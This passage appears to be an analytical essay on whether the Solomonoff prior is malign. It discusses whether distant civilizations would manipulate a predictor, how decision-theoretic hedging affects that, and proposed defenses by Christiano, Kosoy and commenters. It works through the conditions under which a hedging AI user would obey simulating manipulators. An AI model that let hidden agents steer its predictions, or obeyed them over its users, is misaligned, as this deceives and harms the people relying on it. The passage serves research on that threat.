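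Civilizations might not converge on one decision theory, because a decision theory can approve of itself. A CDT civilization sees no benefit in adopting FDT for the sake of distant users, so two civilizations that started with different theories could think for a billion years and still disagree. Values may be even more stable, because a civilization can care only about its own planets without making any error of reasoning.

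Christiano seems to treat the question as partly shared across civilizations. After defending a large advantage in bits, he said his main remaining uncertainty was whether any sophisticated civilizations would be motivated to manipulate the predictor. He thought this might depend on the kind of predictor and on how much reasoning the civilizations have time to do, since these determine whether the prediction is connected to their decisions in the way that matters for decision theory. A large g can't remove a doubt about whether *any* civilization is motivated.

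Doubts about decision theory weaken the malignity claim most if the user's predictor only reasons about civilizations, because a civilization then has a reason to manipulate it under non-causal theories but not under causal decision theory (CDT). If the predictor runs the civilizations' programs, a CDT civilization can also have a reason to manipulate it, so convergence on CDT would not by itself make f zero.

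### A civilization that is unsure of its decision theory

So far, each civilization has been certain of one decision theory. A civilization might instead be 90% sure of CDT and give the rest of its credence to EDT or FDT. Philosophers call this decision-theoretic uncertainty, and they disagree about how an agent should act under it.

*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, discusses a version of Newcomb's problem for an altruist. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only box B, and is empty otherwise. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only box B. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, then under EDT, taking only box B saves 9.9 lives in expectation and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. An agent that weights these differences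 by its credence in each theory will take only box B if its credence in EDT is above about 10%.

This threshold is lower in a large universe. If 1,000 people who reason alike face the same choice, one agent's one-boxing is evidence that they all one-box, which raises the stakes under EDT to 8,800 lives. The stakes under CDT are still one life, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the others' choices. The threshold therefore falls to a credence in EDT of just over 0.01%. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that altruists should usually act as EDT recommends even if they think CDT is much more likely to be right, and say the argument works equally well for FDT.

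The argument assumes that an agent should hedge between theories. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the general rule of weighting each theory's evaluation of an option by one's credence in that theory. On a rival view, My Favorite Theory, the agent should follow whichever theory it thinks most likely.

MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with two cases. In the first, the agent can take a stick of gum as well as an opaque box, which holds a million doses of the cure only if the predictor foresaw that the agent would leave the gum. Leaving the gum seems right. In the second, a transparent box certainly holds a million doses, and an opaque box holds another million and a stick of gum only if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone. Taking both boxes seems right here, because taking only the opaque box gains just the gum under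 EDT and gives up a million doses under CDT. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box in both cases, and CDT recommends taking everything in both, so neither theory matches both intuitions, but hedging does. They also mention an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT. This is some evidence that humans hedge, but little evidence about civilizations billions of years older.

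Hedging would greatly affect f. In the earlier example of a predictor that only reasons about civilizations, writing is worth 0.9 − c under FDT and −c under CDT, where c is the value of the resources it uses up. If the civilization's credence in FDT is p, the weighted value is

p(0.9 − c) − (1 − p)c = 0.9p − c

so it writes if c is below 0.9p. At a credence of 1%, the limit is 0.009. For a civilization that needs only a ten-billionth of its resources, a credence in FDT of about one in nine billion is enough. If every civilization were 99% sure of CDT and hedged like this, f could be 1. If every civilization followed its favourite theory instead, f would be 0. Convergence on CDT would therefore protect the user of this predictor only if the civilizations were almost certain of it or refused to hedge.

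Correlated civilizations raise the limit further. If 1,000 civilizations share the same values and each has its own user to influence, the limit on c at a credence of 1% rises from 0.009 to about 0.82. This depends on the civilization caring about all 1,000 users' worlds, which corresponds to the altruism that MacAskill and colleagues assume.

However, the wager favours non-causal reasoning, which does not always favour manipulation. In the earlier game between two civilizations that were also users, manipulating was better by 2 under CDT, but under FDT it was worse by 3 for civilizations with the same decision function. A hedging civilization in that game abstains if its credence in FDT is above 40%. If it has 1,000 copies that share its values, each facing its own rival, the threshold drops to about 0.07%. The wager would then lead even civilizations that are nearly sure of CDT to abstain.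 It makes f larger if non-causal reasoning favours manipulation and smaller if such reasoning favours restraint.

One critic of the wager would give EDT zero credence because it pays in XOR Blackmail, the case with the letter about termites. This objection does little to weaken the wager, since FDT refuses to pay and can take EDT's place. Another objection is that some agents who reason like the civilization may want the opposite of what it wants, so their success would count as a loss. If 510 of the 1,000 correlated civilizations share its values and 490 have exactly opposed ones, the gains and losses nearly cancel, and the multiplier falls from 1,000 to 20. Caspar Oesterheld, a co-author of the wager, thinks helpful correlations are probably more common than harmful ones.

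MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that hedging requires a common scale for the value of an act under different theories, and that an infinite number of correlated agents would raise further problems. Another worry is that a civilization that hedges against a one-in-nine-billion chance of being wrong about CDT is letting a tiny probability of a huge payoff decide everything, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. A civilization could reasonably refuse to act on a theory it finds absurd, but that refusal would be harder to defend if its credence in the theory were 10%, which is closer to what the current debate among philosophers would justify.

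An uncertain civilization can also do more research first. In another of the wager paper's examples, an agent can pay $5 for a book from the year 10,000 that settles which decision theory is correct. Buying it seems sensible when lives are at stake, although an agent that simply did what the correct theory recommends would have no use for it. A civilization with a billion years available could try to settle the question itself before manipulating an output channel. If the question can be settled, uncertainty within civilizations would tend to disappear, and the outcome would again depend on which theory they converge on.

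### Decision theory on the user's side

The user can try to prevent manipulation even if the civilizations are willing to attempt it. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano said that ruling out malign hypotheses basically requires a decision-theoretic approach, because they otherwise benefit from concentrating on the predictions most worth influencing. He meant that the user should have a utility function, choose acts by their expected utility, and use Solomonoff prediction only to learn how its choices correlate with what it values.

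Such a utility function would still use the universal prior to decide how much different possible universes count, but it would no longer refer to the user's own experiences. This matters because the 400 bits in Christiano's illustration come entirely from the rule that reads off the camera. A user that cares about universes, and not about what its camera will show next, has no need to favour programs with a short output rule. As Christiano put it, malign hypotheses dominate the prediction of his experiences but not the things he considers morally valuable.

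Kosoy asked whether the idea was to use a decision theory that blocks acausal bargains, and Christiano answered that any method of evaluating policies by their consequences seems to be enough. Kosoy also asked about a user that finds real evidence of simulation, such as a physical constant whose exact value simulators like to use. It would then be rational to think about what the simulators will do. Christiano's approach allows for this, because the user can still prioritize the larger stakes in the real universe.

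Kosoy's own approach first removes from the hypotheses the rules that connect a universe to one observer's sensations, so a malign program would no longer gain a huge advantage from them. The user could then apply a confidence threshold and decline to act when hypotheses it still takes seriously disagree. Christiano pointed out that such a threshold is useless once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so the honest hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of them. Refusals by civilizations could help meet this condition. If one in a thousand manipulates, the honest hypothesis is within that margin whenever g is at most 40. Christiano doubted that removing the rules would be enough to bring the honest hypothesis that close, while Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis would explain about the laws of physics that the true one doesn't.

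*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers giving more weight to predictors whose decisions affect a large part of the universe. Aliens might fill some of their galaxies with "zoo" planets that physically resemble the user's, but a single natural planet would usually have more influence than a single zoo. However, importance is hard to measure before the user knows much about the universe. If the measure overvalued some barren region of space, the aliens could give that region to the zoos and regain their weight. The post expresses pessimism about finding a measure that avoids this problem, and Christiano was also pessimistic.

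A commenter replied that nobody needs to design such a measure by hand, since an agent with the right utility function will automatically give more weight to the places where its choices matter. In the commenter's view, the user first has to make the correct hypothesis roughly as probable as the malicious ones, and then has to choose well while all of them remain possible. For the first part, the commenter suggested letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code using few bits. A program that searches for where this code is running would then be much shorter, which would reduce the correct hypothesis's disadvantage.

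The second part still requires the right utility function, so a user that has to learn its values from a human remains vulnerable, as in Kosoy's example of Mu. The commenter suggested that the learner concentrate on the near future. Malicious hypotheses have to agree with the honest one until they are ready to deceive, so the learner could discount any period about which its hypotheses disagree and learn only what its teacher wants to achieve before then. The commenter considered it plausible, but not proven, that this would teach the learner sensible short-term goals.

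A user can also be unsure of its decision theory, and hedging between theories may then make it easier to manipulate. In the earlier comparison of a real user with 999 simulated ones, ignoring the simulators was better by about 9 under CDT with thirding, while obeying them was better by 988 under EDT with thirding. A user that weights these differences by its credence in each theory will obey once its credence in EDT exceeds about 0.9%. If it combines EDT with halving instead, ignoring the simulators is better under both theories, so hedging between them doesn't change its choice.
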